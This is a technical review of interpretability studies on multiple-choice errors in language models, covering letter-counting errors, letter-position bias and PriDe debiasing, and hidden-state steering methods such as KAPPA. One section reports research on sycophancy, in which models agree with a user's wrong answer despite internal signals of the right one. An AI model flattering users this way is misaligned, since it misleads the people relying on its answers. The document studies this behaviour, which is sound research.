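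Removing components would have been more informative, but it failed in Pythia 1B. Zeroing the two heads that most directly promoted "cat" left the probability of "dog" near zero and also hurt the control. Liu also ran a version with four labels (dog, cat, bird and fish). In three models, uniform labels cut accuracy to zero, from 78 to 92 percent with balanced labels. This version is closer to a four-option question, but the paper gives no layer-by-layer readings for it.

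### Counting letters

Models also make errors that nobody induced, such as their well-known mistakes in counting letters. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, had models complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Linear probes on the last token of the word recovered the count more than 80 percent of the time at most layers. The probes did worse on the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information had not reached that position.

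The researchers then followed the output layer by layer on about 100 questions that the model got wrong. They report that the final feed-forward network in Llama 3.2 3B suppresses about 7.5 percent of the right answer's probability. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the suppression is more spread out. The second-to-last feed-forward network accounts for about 4 percent, the last layer's attention for about 9 percent, and the last layer's feed-forward network for about 8 percent.

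These percentages don't directly measure a loss of probability. Datta and colleagues computed

gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the right answer)

and treated any increase in the gap as suppression. Suppose that the last network raises the wrong count from 30 to 40 percent and the right count from 28 to 31 percent. The gap grows from 2 points to 9, although the right answer has become more likely.

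Selecting only wrong answers could also make Llama's last feed-forward network look as if it suppresses right answers, even if it only adds random noise to the scores. Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over the three counts. Noise would push some questions toward a wrong count, and a sample of wrong answers would contain more of these questions. In a sample of correct answers, the same noise would make the network seem to help. Repeating the calculation on correct answers would show how much of the 7.5 percent comes from this selection.

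Qwen's case looks different because the model nearly always answered 1, and adjusting the scores can correct such a fixed preference. In patching experiments, Datta and colleagues did find a head in Qwen's last layer whose output lowered the right count's score, but they didn't test whether removing the late components corrects the wrong answers.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Other experiments use real four-option questions but add a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way on MMLU questions, and they agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7 percent of the time on average. The paper tracked each letter's score through the layers, rescaled so that the lowest of the four is 0 and the highest is 1.

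In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right letter nor the user's letter had a clear advantage in layers 1 to 10. From about layer 16, the right letter pulled ahead when the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's letter pulled ahead when the prompt contained the user's opinion. Despite the paper's title, the right answer never led strongly in the runs that went wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the opinion keeps the preference for the right answer from forming. Their patching test adds little about where this happens, because they patched Llama at its last layer, 32, where copying a state carries over the finished answer.

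Chen and colleagues located the opinion's effect more precisely in the same model. They used science and medical questions from MMLU that Llama answered correctly on its own, even with the letters or option texts swapped, but got wrong once the user endorsed a wrong option. They copied the last token's state from the run without an opinion into two other runs, one with the opinion and one with the right option's letter changed. Copying had almost no effect before layer 17 when only the letter had changed, but it began to restore the right answer at around layer 12 when the user had stated an opinion.

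The opinion thus reaches the last token before the model retrieves any answer, and the later layers then retrieve the wrong one. Removing a small set of early heads that carry the opinion eliminated most of the errors and barely changed accuracy on the plain questions. Although this brought back the right answer, no later layer had overridden it, because it had not led at any layer. Chen and colleagues found the same order of events in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, where more heads carried the opinion.

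Doubt without a suggested answer works differently. When the user replied to a correct answer only with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, and replacing their outputs with those from before the user's reply moved the model back toward it. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the right answer. They do in a sense, but the conversation's text already contained that answer, and the heads come before the layer at which the answer appears in the projection.

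Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the strongest claim that later layers override a right answer. The prompts state an answer to a trivia question and ask "Am I correct?", so the model judges one answer instead of choosing among several. At each layer, Pandey projected the hidden state onto the vocabulary and computed how strongly it favoured one reply over its opposite. Pandey then subtracted the average for trials where the model wrongly agreed from the average for trials where it disagreed.

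| Model | Layers | Largest difference | At layer | Difference at the end | Excess of peak over end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 20.1 | 19 | 8.9 | 127% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 6.6 | 30 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 1.9 | 80 | 1.9 | 0% |

Pandey interprets the peaks in the two smaller models as a sign that they detect the right answer and then override it in later layers. But Mistral's peak comes only two layers before the end, and Llama 3.1 70B shows no fall. Pandey suggests that the override becomes more distributed in large models, but the three models come from different families, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

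The measure also can't show that the model's preference reversed within a trial. For example, a middle layer might favour disagreement by 12 points in the trials where the model ends up disagreeing, and agreement by 8 points in the others, a difference of 20. If the last layer favours the same replies by 5 and 4 points, the difference falls to 9, but the preference may have stayed the same throughout every trial.

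The same paper gives stronger evidence that models use a signal that the user is wrong. Silencing 13 attention heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of wrongly agreeing with the user from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy at judging statements stayed at about 70 percent. These heads help the model disagree when the user is wrong. To show an override, researchers would need to find components that counteract these heads and show that removing those components makes the model disagree with the user.

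### Ordinary four-option questions

When nobody misleads the model, accuracy rarely falls in the later layers. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) projected every layer of four models on 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. They define the decision layer as the one where the model's eventual choice rises most in the ranking of the four letters. The table shows accuracy just before the decision layer, at that layer, and at the end.

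| Questions | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Granite 3.3 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASC (science facts) | 31 → 70 → 72 | 28 → 59 → 74 | 27 → 51 → 67 | 38 → 56 → 62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 23 → 58 → 61 | 25 → 45 → 59 | 32 → 45 → 47 | 30 → 46 → 49 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26 → 87 → 86 | 24 → 63 → 80 | 30 → 56 → 72 | 45 → 68 → 76 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate level) | 24 → 40 → 41 | 29 → 41 → 32 | 27 → 36 → 41 | 27 → 33 → 37 |

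The decision layer is 25 of 36 in Qwen, 20 of 32 in Mistral, and usually 18 of 32 in Llama and 32 of 40 in Granite. Accuracy rises after this layer in 14 of the 16 cases. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly found that later layers in Olmo mostly strengthened a correct choice. DoLa, a decoding method covered in a later section, relies on such improvement because it favours words whose scores rise between earlier and later layers. Removing the layers after the decision would lower Llama's accuracy by 14 to 17 points on three of the four benchmarks, although Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that these layers could be removed with little loss.

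A rise in average accuracy could still hide some suppressed answers. For Qwen, the published rankings show that there can't be many. On MMLU-Pro, the option that Qwen finally chose had an average rank of 1.09 at layer 25. Every question where another option was still in the lead adds at least 0.01 to that average, so Qwen's top option can have differed between layer 25 and the output on at most 9 of the 100 questions. Call the number that went from right to wrong *x* and the number that went from wrong to right *y*. Accuracy rose by 3 points, so

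y − x = 3 and x + y ≤ 9

which means that *x* is at most 3. The same calculation gives at most one such question on QASC, one on CommonsenseQA and two on SuperGPQA. Qwen made 140 errors on the four benchmarks, and on at most 7 of them, or 5 percent, did the right option lead at layer 25.

Llama's ranking is much less settled at its decision layer, layer 18. On CommonsenseQA, the option it eventually chose had an average rank of 1.52 at that layer, so the right option could have ranked first on anywhere from none to 17 of its 20 errors. In all the models, lower-ranked options change rank more than the top one does, but this matters less here because only a change at the top alters the answer.

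Accuracy falls substantially in only one case, Llama on SuperGPQA, where it drops from 41 percent at layer 23 to 32 percent at the final layer. By the same reasoning, the right option led at layer 23 on between 9 and 33 of Llama's 68 errors. A random choice among the four letters would have been right on about 17 of the 68, so even this case doesn't clearly show that the model had found the answers. After fine-tuning on similar questions, Llama's decision layer on this benchmark moved to layer 18, and accuracy rose from 31 percent at that layer to 40 percent at the final one.

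Aravindan and Kejriwal didn't remove or patch any components, so suppression remains only a possible explanation for Llama's errors. Their projections would also miss a right answer that a middle layer stored in another form, such as the option's position. Testing for suppression would mean collecting questions that Llama gets wrong without a misleading prompt, choosing a middle layer using other questions, and then searching for late components whose removal corrects more answers than it spoils. A roughly similar test supported suppression in GPT-J when the prompt contained false examples. For ordinary multiple-choice errors, none of these experiments goes beyond the first two steps, and an override after layer 25 could explain little in Qwen3 4B.

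## How much of the loss comes from preferences for certain letters or positions?

A fixed preference for certain letters usually lowers a model's accuracy only slightly. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) studied 41 models and found that correcting this preference added an average of 0.5 points on questions with three or more options. But the loss varies widely. For one base model on HellaSwag, the correction added 24 points, almost exactly as much as reading the answer from the model's best attention head.

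### How a letter prior changes the answer

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested LLaMA 30B on a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions in which each letter was the right answer equally often. The model chose A on 34.6 percent of them and D on 15.8 percent. Across the whole benchmark, its accuracy rose from 53.1 to 68.2 percent when they moved every right answer to A, and fell to 41.2 percent when they moved them all to D.

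Their correction method, PriDe, treats the probability of a letter as the product of two preferences, one for the letter and one for the option beside it:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × preference(option at that letter)

Suppose that mercury is option B in the metals question, and that the model has a prior of 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the other letters. Dividing the observed probabilities by the prior and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the model's preference for each option:

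| Letter | Observed | Prior | Observed ÷ prior | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The model outputs A, although mercury would score highest without the letter prior. The prior raises A's score by ln 2, or about 0.69, relative to each other letter, so it can put A ahead of a better option only if that option leads by less than 0.69.

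To estimate the prior, PriDe presents a question in four rotated orders, so that each option appears once beside each letter. It then averages the logarithm of each letter's probability:

prior(letter) ∝ exp( average of ln P(letter) over the four orders )

The four options contribute the same total to every letter's average, so any difference between the averages comes from the model's preference for certain letters. This preference, called the prior, can be estimated without knowing the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues estimated it on 5 percent of the questions and applied the average of those estimates to the rest.

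The method assumes that reordering the options doesn't change how much the model prefers each one. Using one average prior also assumes that the letter preference is similar across questions.

### Letter or position?

A normally labels the first option, so a model that favors A may prefer either the letter or the position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels, listing them as B, D, A, C, for example. They calculated accuracy separately for each correct letter and used the standard deviation of these accuracies to measure imbalance. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, shuffling the labels reduced the imbalance only from 5.5 to 5.1 points. Removing the labels and asking for the option's text reduced it to 1.0, so the model's preference was mostly for letters.

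Position matters more in some other models. Removing the labels increased LLaMA 2 13B's imbalance from 7.5 to 9.6 points, perhaps because its letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out. But for the open models, this test also changed the scoring method, because the researchers now compared the probabilities of whole option texts.

Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar test on models that answer questions about images. They listed the labels from A to D and then from D to A. On hard questions, LLaVA 1.5 13B chose A nearly three times as often as A was right, even when A was listed last. On easy questions, it had almost no preference for A. We would expect this pattern if the model gave A a fixed advantage, because that would change its answer only when it scored the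 options about equally.

Qwen2.5-VL 3B's accuracy on medium-difficulty aircraft questions that included the aircraft's names fell from 98.0 to 43.1 percent when the options were labeled D to A instead of A to D. Atabuzzaman and colleagues describe only a mild preference for A in this model on easy and medium questions, which seems too weak to explain the fall. The model may have chosen the right option but output the letter that normally labels that position. Such a binding error could leave all four letters equally common in the answers, so dividing by a letter prior wouldn't correct it.

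### Other symbols

Replacing the letters doesn't reliably remove the preference. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues used numbers, LLaVA favoured 1 instead of A. *ABCD* (2026) tested giving every option the same label, such as a dash or an X, so that no label had an advantage. The paper suggests that even a shared X introduces a bias, because people often use it to mark wrong answers.

The symbols can also affect accuracy without favouring any option. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* compared 48 prompt formats on image questions and rotated the options to control for their order. LLaVA-OV's accuracy still differed by nearly 50 points between two formats on the same benchmark. Tokenization is part of the cause. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the prompt never contains the separate token A that the model has to output. The accuracy of Gemma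 3, whose tokenizer always kept the letter separate, varied least.

### Where GPT-2's preference for A comes from

In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) traced a strong preference for A to particular parts of GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019. On questions where A was wrong, GPT-2 Large still answered A at least 97.6 percent of the time in each of five datasets. The preference persisted when they replaced the questions with random words or characters, so it didn't depend on the content.

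A feed-forward network's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σ kₙ · vₙ

The weights kₙ depend on the prompt, while the value vectors vₙ are learned in training. Li and Gao projected the value vectors onto the vocabulary and found a few, mostly in late layers, that strongly raised the score of A. For one vector in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Large, the top tokens included "A", "An" and "Aim". Some attention heads also attended more to the letter A than to the letter of the correct answer.

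They then edited these value vectors:

new v = v − W_U[A] + 8 · W_U[B/C/D/E]

Here W_U[A] is the row of the output matrix for A. After the edit, GPT-2 Large scored 96.7 percent on held-out ARC-Challenge questions. But the paper uses "B/C/D/E" for whichever letter is correct, so the edit appears to add the correct answer's direction, and the score is not evidence that the model had known the answers. An edit that raised B, C and D equally couldn't change which of them ranked highest. A fairer test would subtract only the direction for A and include questions where A is correct.

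The choice of questions also affects the finding that the last one or two layers favour the right letter over A. A was never the right answer in these questions, so any component that lowered A's score would seem to favour the right answer.

### How many errors does the correction recover?

Zheng and colleagues broke down the answers that PriDe changed on MMLU questions asked without worked examples. The table converts their figures into percentages of all questions, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of the model's errors.

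| Model | Accuracy before | Answers changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 33.7 | 27.2 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 13 |
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 11.8 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 8 |
| LLaMA 65B | 56.9 | 17.0 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 13 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 35.8 | 37.2 | 12.4 | 8.3 | 19 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.8 | 11.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 8 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 64.0 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 9 |

The correction fixed 8 to 19 percent of these models' errors, but it also changed almost as many right answers to wrong ones, so the net gain was small. When it changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random choice among the other three options. The new answer was usually the model's original second choice.

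PriDe added an average of 1.2 points on MMLU across 20 models without worked examples, and 0.7 points with five. Averaging each model's probabilities over all four rotations of the answer options added 4.9 points without examples. We can't attribute that gain to letter preferences alone, because the method combines four runs of the model and also evens out other effects of option order.

Ok and colleagues explain why the two methods differ. They present each question in rotated orders and split the unevenness of the answers into two factors:

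unevenness = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model picks a different option when the options are reordered. The skew measures how strongly its answers to those questions favour certain letters. A model that picks mercury in all four orders gives each letter once, so only questions with changing answers can make the letter counts uneven.

Dividing by the prior reduced the skew by about a third but left the flip rate almost unchanged. If PriDe's assumptions held exactly and its estimate were perfect, the corrected answer to each question would be the same in all four orders. Most of the instability must therefore come from something else, such as an imperfect estimate or preferences that vary with the question. Flips were most common when the model's top two options had similar probabilities.

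Combining each order with its reverse eliminated about a third of the flips and added 2.8 points of accuracy. But the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, so much of the new stability came from consistently wrong answers. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, similarly found that averaging over rotations made the answers of seven models that process images less sensitive to a reversed list, but whether accuracy improved depended on the model family.

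### Debiased outputs and attention heads

Tulchinskii and colleagues compared their query-key score with PriDe as well as with the raw output. These are the results for the base version of LLaMA 3.1 8B, in percent:

| Questions | Output, no examples | PriDe | Best head | Output, five examples | PriDe | Best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| CosmosQA | 80.6 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 86.1 | 87.0 | 85.4 |
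| HellaSwag | 38.8 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 64.9 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 67.0 |

Without worked examples, PriDe closes nearly all of the gap on HellaSwag and slightly outperforms the head on CosmosQA and HaluDialogue. So for this model, the output scores were enough to get almost all of the improvement that had seemed to require reading an attention head. Some of this improvement may come from correcting a preference for the two added options, "I don't know" and "None of the above", rather than for some of the letters A to D. With five examples, the head is clearly better only on HaluDialogue.

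For LLaMA 2 7B, however, PriDe lowered MMLU accuracy from 26.7 to 15.5 percent when the prompt had no examples. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, which used only the four real options, PriDe raised the same model's accuracy from 35.8 to 40.2 percent. The added options, E and F, may explain the difference. If they stay on the last two lines in every order, their estimated prior includes the model's tendency not to choose what those options say. Dividing by that small prior would make the model choose them more often.

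With five examples, PriDe came within a point of LLaMA 2 7B's best head on every benchmark except HaluDialogue, where the head led by 42.8 to 36.1 percent. Tulchinskii and colleagues conclude that debiasing addresses only part of the problem, and the HaluDialogue results support this. On the other benchmarks, the two methods could have similar accuracy but correct different questions, so a count of the errors that only the head recovers would be more informative.

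### The baseline a probe has to beat

A linear probe adds a constant to each letter's score, which can cancel a fixed letter preference (see the section on measurement). A fair comparison therefore uses model outputs with the same correction, which PriDe can make without labels. If each letter is right equally often in the training data, fitting the probe corrects for the preference automatically, because with no penalty on the constants, the best fit gives each letter an average probability equal to its share of the right answers.

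The number of runs should match too. If a researcher averages the output over four orders, the probe should get the same four orders.

This baseline applies the same constants to every question, so it can't correct for a letter preference that changes from question to question. A probe might do better because it learns to detect such a preference in the hidden state and offset it. Checking whether the probe's advantage persists after averaging both methods over all the rotations would help rule out this explanation.

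A fixed preference for certain letters is unlikely to explain the gap of about 20 points that Park and colleagues found on TruthfulQA, since they had already balanced the option orders and prompt formats. Their main models were also instruction-tuned. When Zheng and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models without worked examples, PriDe never added more than 3.8 points on any of three benchmarks, even without a specially balanced format. TruthfulQA wasn't one of those benchmarks, so the probe still needs to be compared directly with a debiased output. But even a correction several times larger than average would leave most of the gap.

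## Can changing the hidden state restore the right answer?

Editing the hidden state can correct many of a model's wrong answers, but a successful edit is weak evidence that the model already had the right answers. Park and colleagues tested KAPPA, which pushes a model's output toward the knowledge probe's predicted answer. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7 to as much as 73.5 percent. On GSM8K, where the probe was less accurate than Qwen3 14B, KAPPA lowered Qwen's accuracy from 63.5 to 53.0 percent.

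### How KAPPA computes the edit

KAPPA uses a knowledge probe and a prediction probe trained on the same layer. Each gives one score per option:

s_K = W_K · h + b_K (knowledge scores)

s_P = W_P · h + b_P (prediction scores)

The method looks for the state h′ closest to h whose prediction scores equal the original knowledge scores:

minimise ‖h′ − h‖² subject to W_P · h′ + b_P = s_K

The solution takes three steps.

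1. Each row of W_P is a direction in the space of hidden states. Moving h at right angles to all of these rows changes no prediction score and only makes the edit larger. The smallest edit is therefore a combination of the rows, h′ = h + W_Pᵀ · c, where c holds one number per option.
2. Putting this into the constraint gives W_P · W_Pᵀ · c = s_K − s_P.
3. If no row of W_P is a combination of the others, we can solve for c, which gives

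h′ = h + W_Pᵀ · (W_P · W_Pᵀ)⁻¹ · (s_K − s_P)

Take a question with two options and a hidden state of only three numbers, h = (2, 1, 3). Suppose that the prediction scores are simply the first two numbers, and the knowledge scores also depend on the third:

| | Prediction score | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | h₁ = 2 | h₁ − 0.5 · h₃ = 0.5 |
| Option 2 | h₂ = 1 | h₂ + 0.2 · h₃ = 1.6 |

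The prediction probe scores option 1 highest, and the knowledge probe scores option 2 highest. Here W_P · W_Pᵀ is the identity matrix, so the edit adds the differences, −1.5 and 0.6, to the first two numbers of the hidden state. The edited state is (0.5, 1.6, 3), and the predicted choice changes from option 1 to option 2. The third number stays the same because the prediction probe doesn't use it.

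A slightly smaller edit would also work. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so only option 2's 1.1-point lead matters. The state (0.95, 2.05, 3) has the same lead and is closer to the original.

In the experiments, Park and colleagues set the prediction scores to α times the knowledge scores rather than equal to them, with α = 30 when they edit one layer and α = 10 when they edit three or six. This turns even a very weak preference in the probe into a strong push on the model. For example, if the knowledge probe gives one option 52 percent and the only other option 48, the first option's score is 0.08 points higher. Multiplying by 30 increases that lead to 2.4 points, or odds of about 11 to 1.

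### A fixed vector and a contrast between layers

Park and colleagues compared KAPPA with two earlier methods. The first, contrastive activation addition (CAA), adds the same vector to the hidden state on every question:

v = average of [h(right answer) − h(wrong answer)]

h′ = h + v

To compute v, they ran the model on each training question twice, once with the right option's symbol as the answer and once with a random wrong option's, and recorded the hidden state at that symbol. They chose the layer using validation questions. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which introduced the method, averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise.

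A fixed vector might make a model more cautious in general, but it carries no information about which option is right on a particular question. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes a related limit of CAA, which adds the same amount however strongly the model already shows the desired behaviour. KAPPA computes a new edit for each question, which gives it an advantage over a fixed vector whether or not its theory of two subspaces is correct.

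The second method, *DoLa* (2023), leaves the hidden states alone and changes how the output is computed. It divides each token's probability at the last layer by its probability at an earlier layer and picks the token with the highest ratio. As Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, explain, the earlier layer is the one whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's, within a range of layers chosen on validation data. With invented numbers for the metals question:

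| | A. copper | B. tin | C. mercury | D. zinc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Last layer | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Ratio | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

The model would output B, but the probability of C rose by a larger factor. The probability of D rose by an even larger factor, although it remains very low. DoLa normally avoids choosing such unlikely tokens by excluding those whose final probability is below a set fraction of the highest one. With a fraction of 0.1, DoLa excludes D and chooses C. Park and colleagues set the fraction to zero because the model had to produce only one token, so their version would choose D. This may have put DoLa at a disadvantage.

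### Results

The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is the knowledge probe's accuracy, which the model would match if it always followed the probe.

| Questions | Model | Unedited | DoLa | CAA | KAPPA, 1 layer | KAPPA, 3 layers | KAPPA, 6 layers | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 55.6 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| BBQ-Age | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
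| BBQ-Religion | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.6 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6 | 33.2 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| BBH-Algorithmic | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 42.4 | 45.1 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| BBH-NLP | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8 | 58.5 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 61.9 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| BBQ-Age | Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
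| BBQ-Religion | Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.6 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.8 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| BBH-Algorithmic | Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.0 | 50.4 | 51.2 | 51.5 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| BBH-NLP | Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.1 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 63.6 | 66.2 |

KAPPA usually does best, and DoLa rarely helps. In tests by Sakai and colleagues, DoLa raised the TruthfulQA scores of six older models by 1.6 to 9.3 points, but these were base models that chose among answer texts rather than letters.

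On TruthfulQA, editing six layers with KAPPA closes 86 percent of the accuracy gap between Llama and its probe but only 25 percent for Qwen, even though Qwen's probe is more accurate. With one edited layer, Qwen gains less from KAPPA than from CAA's fixed vector. The best number of layers varies. Llama gains 8.9 points on BBQ-Religion with three edited layers but only 1.2 with six. On the MMLU sets and PubMedQA, where the probe has little or nothing to add, KAPPA's effects range from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 3.5.

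The TruthfulQA gains held when Park and colleagues drew new wrong options ten times, with editing raising Llama's average accuracy from 56.4 to 73.7 percent. Raising α from 30 to 80 in a single layer also improved all six models they tested on TruthfulQA. Qwen3 32B, for example, scored 79.5 percent unedited, 81.3 percent at α = 30 and 84.0 percent at α = 80. But even at α = 80, Qwen 2.5 7B reached only 64.2 percent, 16 points below its probe's accuracy.

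One reason may be that a probe's directions aren't the ones the model's later layers respond to most. Suppose a concept changes only the first number in a hidden state, and the second number shares most of the first one's random variation. A good probe subtracts the second number to cancel this noise. Adding the probe's direction to a state therefore also lowers the second number, which the concept itself never does. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions ranging from such a probe to the difference of averages that CAA uses. They set the strength of each edit so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was. A sweep over layers gave the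 same order in 59 of 60 cases. KAPPA makes the smallest edit that changes the prediction probe's scores, which may not be an efficient way to change the model's output.

### When following the probe makes the model worse

On GSM8K, editing one layer of Qwen3 14B raised the model's agreement with the knowledge probe from 63.5 to 73.8 percent but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points, to slightly below the probe's 56.6 percent. Editing three layers lowered accuracy to 61.3 percent, and editing six lowered it to 60.8 percent.

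A rise in agreement alone doesn't show that an edit recovered knowledge. In this case, KAPPA replaced some of the model's better answers with those of a worse predictor. Park and colleagues, however, describe the higher agreement as a sign that KAPPA helps models use their accessible knowledge.

### Transfer to other questions and formats

Probes trained on one benchmark usually help little on another. Park and colleagues tested this with Llama and reported changes in agreement, not accuracy. The successful cases mostly involved benchmarks that need similar skills. For example, probes from BBH-NLP raised agreement on GSM8K by 4.8 points. But probes from GSM8K or BBH-NLP corrected few answers on BBH-Algorithmic and made many correct answers wrong, especially on questions about the order of events.

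The limited transfer counts against the knowledge probe reading a general signal for "this option is right", because a probe that read such a signal should work on any questions with the same format. The probes seem to depend partly on what distinguishes right options within a particular benchmark, although a model could also represent correctness differently for different skills.

To test KAPPA without listed options, Park and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B write free-form answers and edited the hidden state at one layer for every token. Accuracy rose from 41.7 to 44.2 percent on TruthfulQA, barely changed on BBQ-Age (89.7 to 89.9), and fell slightly on GSM8K (91.6 to 90.7). TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the 2.5-point gain is about 20 questions at most.

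It's also unclear what the edit does here. The probes' four classes stand for the first to fourth options in a list, but these prompts contain no list, so a high knowledge score for "third option" doesn't correspond to any particular answer. The small gain could come from a general shift toward cautious wording, which scores well on TruthfulQA.

### Control over the output is not knowledge

In their slides, Park and colleagues conclude that many errors come from "failing to use knowledge already encoded in the model". KAPPA's success supports the narrower claim that the prediction probe's directions at least partly control Llama's choice, because moving the model's state along them changes the output. This fits the patching results of Wong and colleagues, who could shift the answer by copying their probe's directions at the last token before the letter.

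But the edit also requires a target option, which comes from a probe trained on correct answers. If we replaced the knowledge scores with the benchmark's answer key, the same edit would push the model toward the right option every time. Accuracy could approach 100 percent even on questions about facts the model had never encountered.

KAPPA doesn't use an answer key on the test questions. Its knowledge scores depend on the model's own hidden state, so that state must contain something that predicts the right option, either a computed answer or a cue in the wording (see the section on measurement). The edit transmits whatever the probe has learned, so it works the same way in both cases.

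Since both probes are linear, h′ is a fixed linear function of h plus a constant. KAPPA therefore amounts to inserting a small trained layer into the network. The original weights stay the same, but training on labels has added a connection from the knowledge directions to the prediction directions. Better answers with this layer don't show that the original network could have made the connection.

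A successful edit also does not show that the edited place is special. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) steered models toward truthful answers by editing attention heads selected by probes, and explicitly made no claim about the mechanism. Wang and Veitch repeated that set-up in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), using TruthfulQA and Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-tuned model with 1,024 heads. Simple steering vectors worked much better at 16 probe-chosen heads than at 16 random ones, but when the researchers trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads did about as well. Editing just one head matched fine-tuning the whole model for five of 24 heads picked at random, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. These results are for answers in the model's own words; on multiple-choice scores, the probe-chosen heads kept a slight advantage.

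### Separating the target from the edit

Two related studies separate the effect of the edit from the quality of the probe. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list that paired nouns with action words, followed by filler text and a question about one noun. The pairs were random on every trial, so a probe couldn't learn the pairings from its training labels or identify the right word by its wording. When the probe and the output disagreed, the researchers pushed the last token's hidden state from the average state for the output's word toward the average state for the probe's word.

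This raised accuracy by an average of 16.8 points across eight models, and by 43 points in Pythia 1.4B, a small open base model. A random push of the same size repaired only 2 to 18 percent of errors. The edit also made some correct answers wrong, with models keeping between 64 and 97 percent of the answers they had right before. The pairs were new each time, so these repairs are better evidence than the TruthfulQA results that the hidden state contained the right answer to the particular question.

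In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) applied a similar edit to saved copies of Pythia models from different points in training. They aimed the edit toward the correct word, toward the probe's choice, or in a random direction. The figures are the percentage of errors each version of the edit repaired.

| Model | Training step | Errors | Correct word | Probe's choice | Random direction |
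|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 80 | 19 | 4 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 89 | 64 | 8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 46 | 16 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 87 | 55 | 8 |

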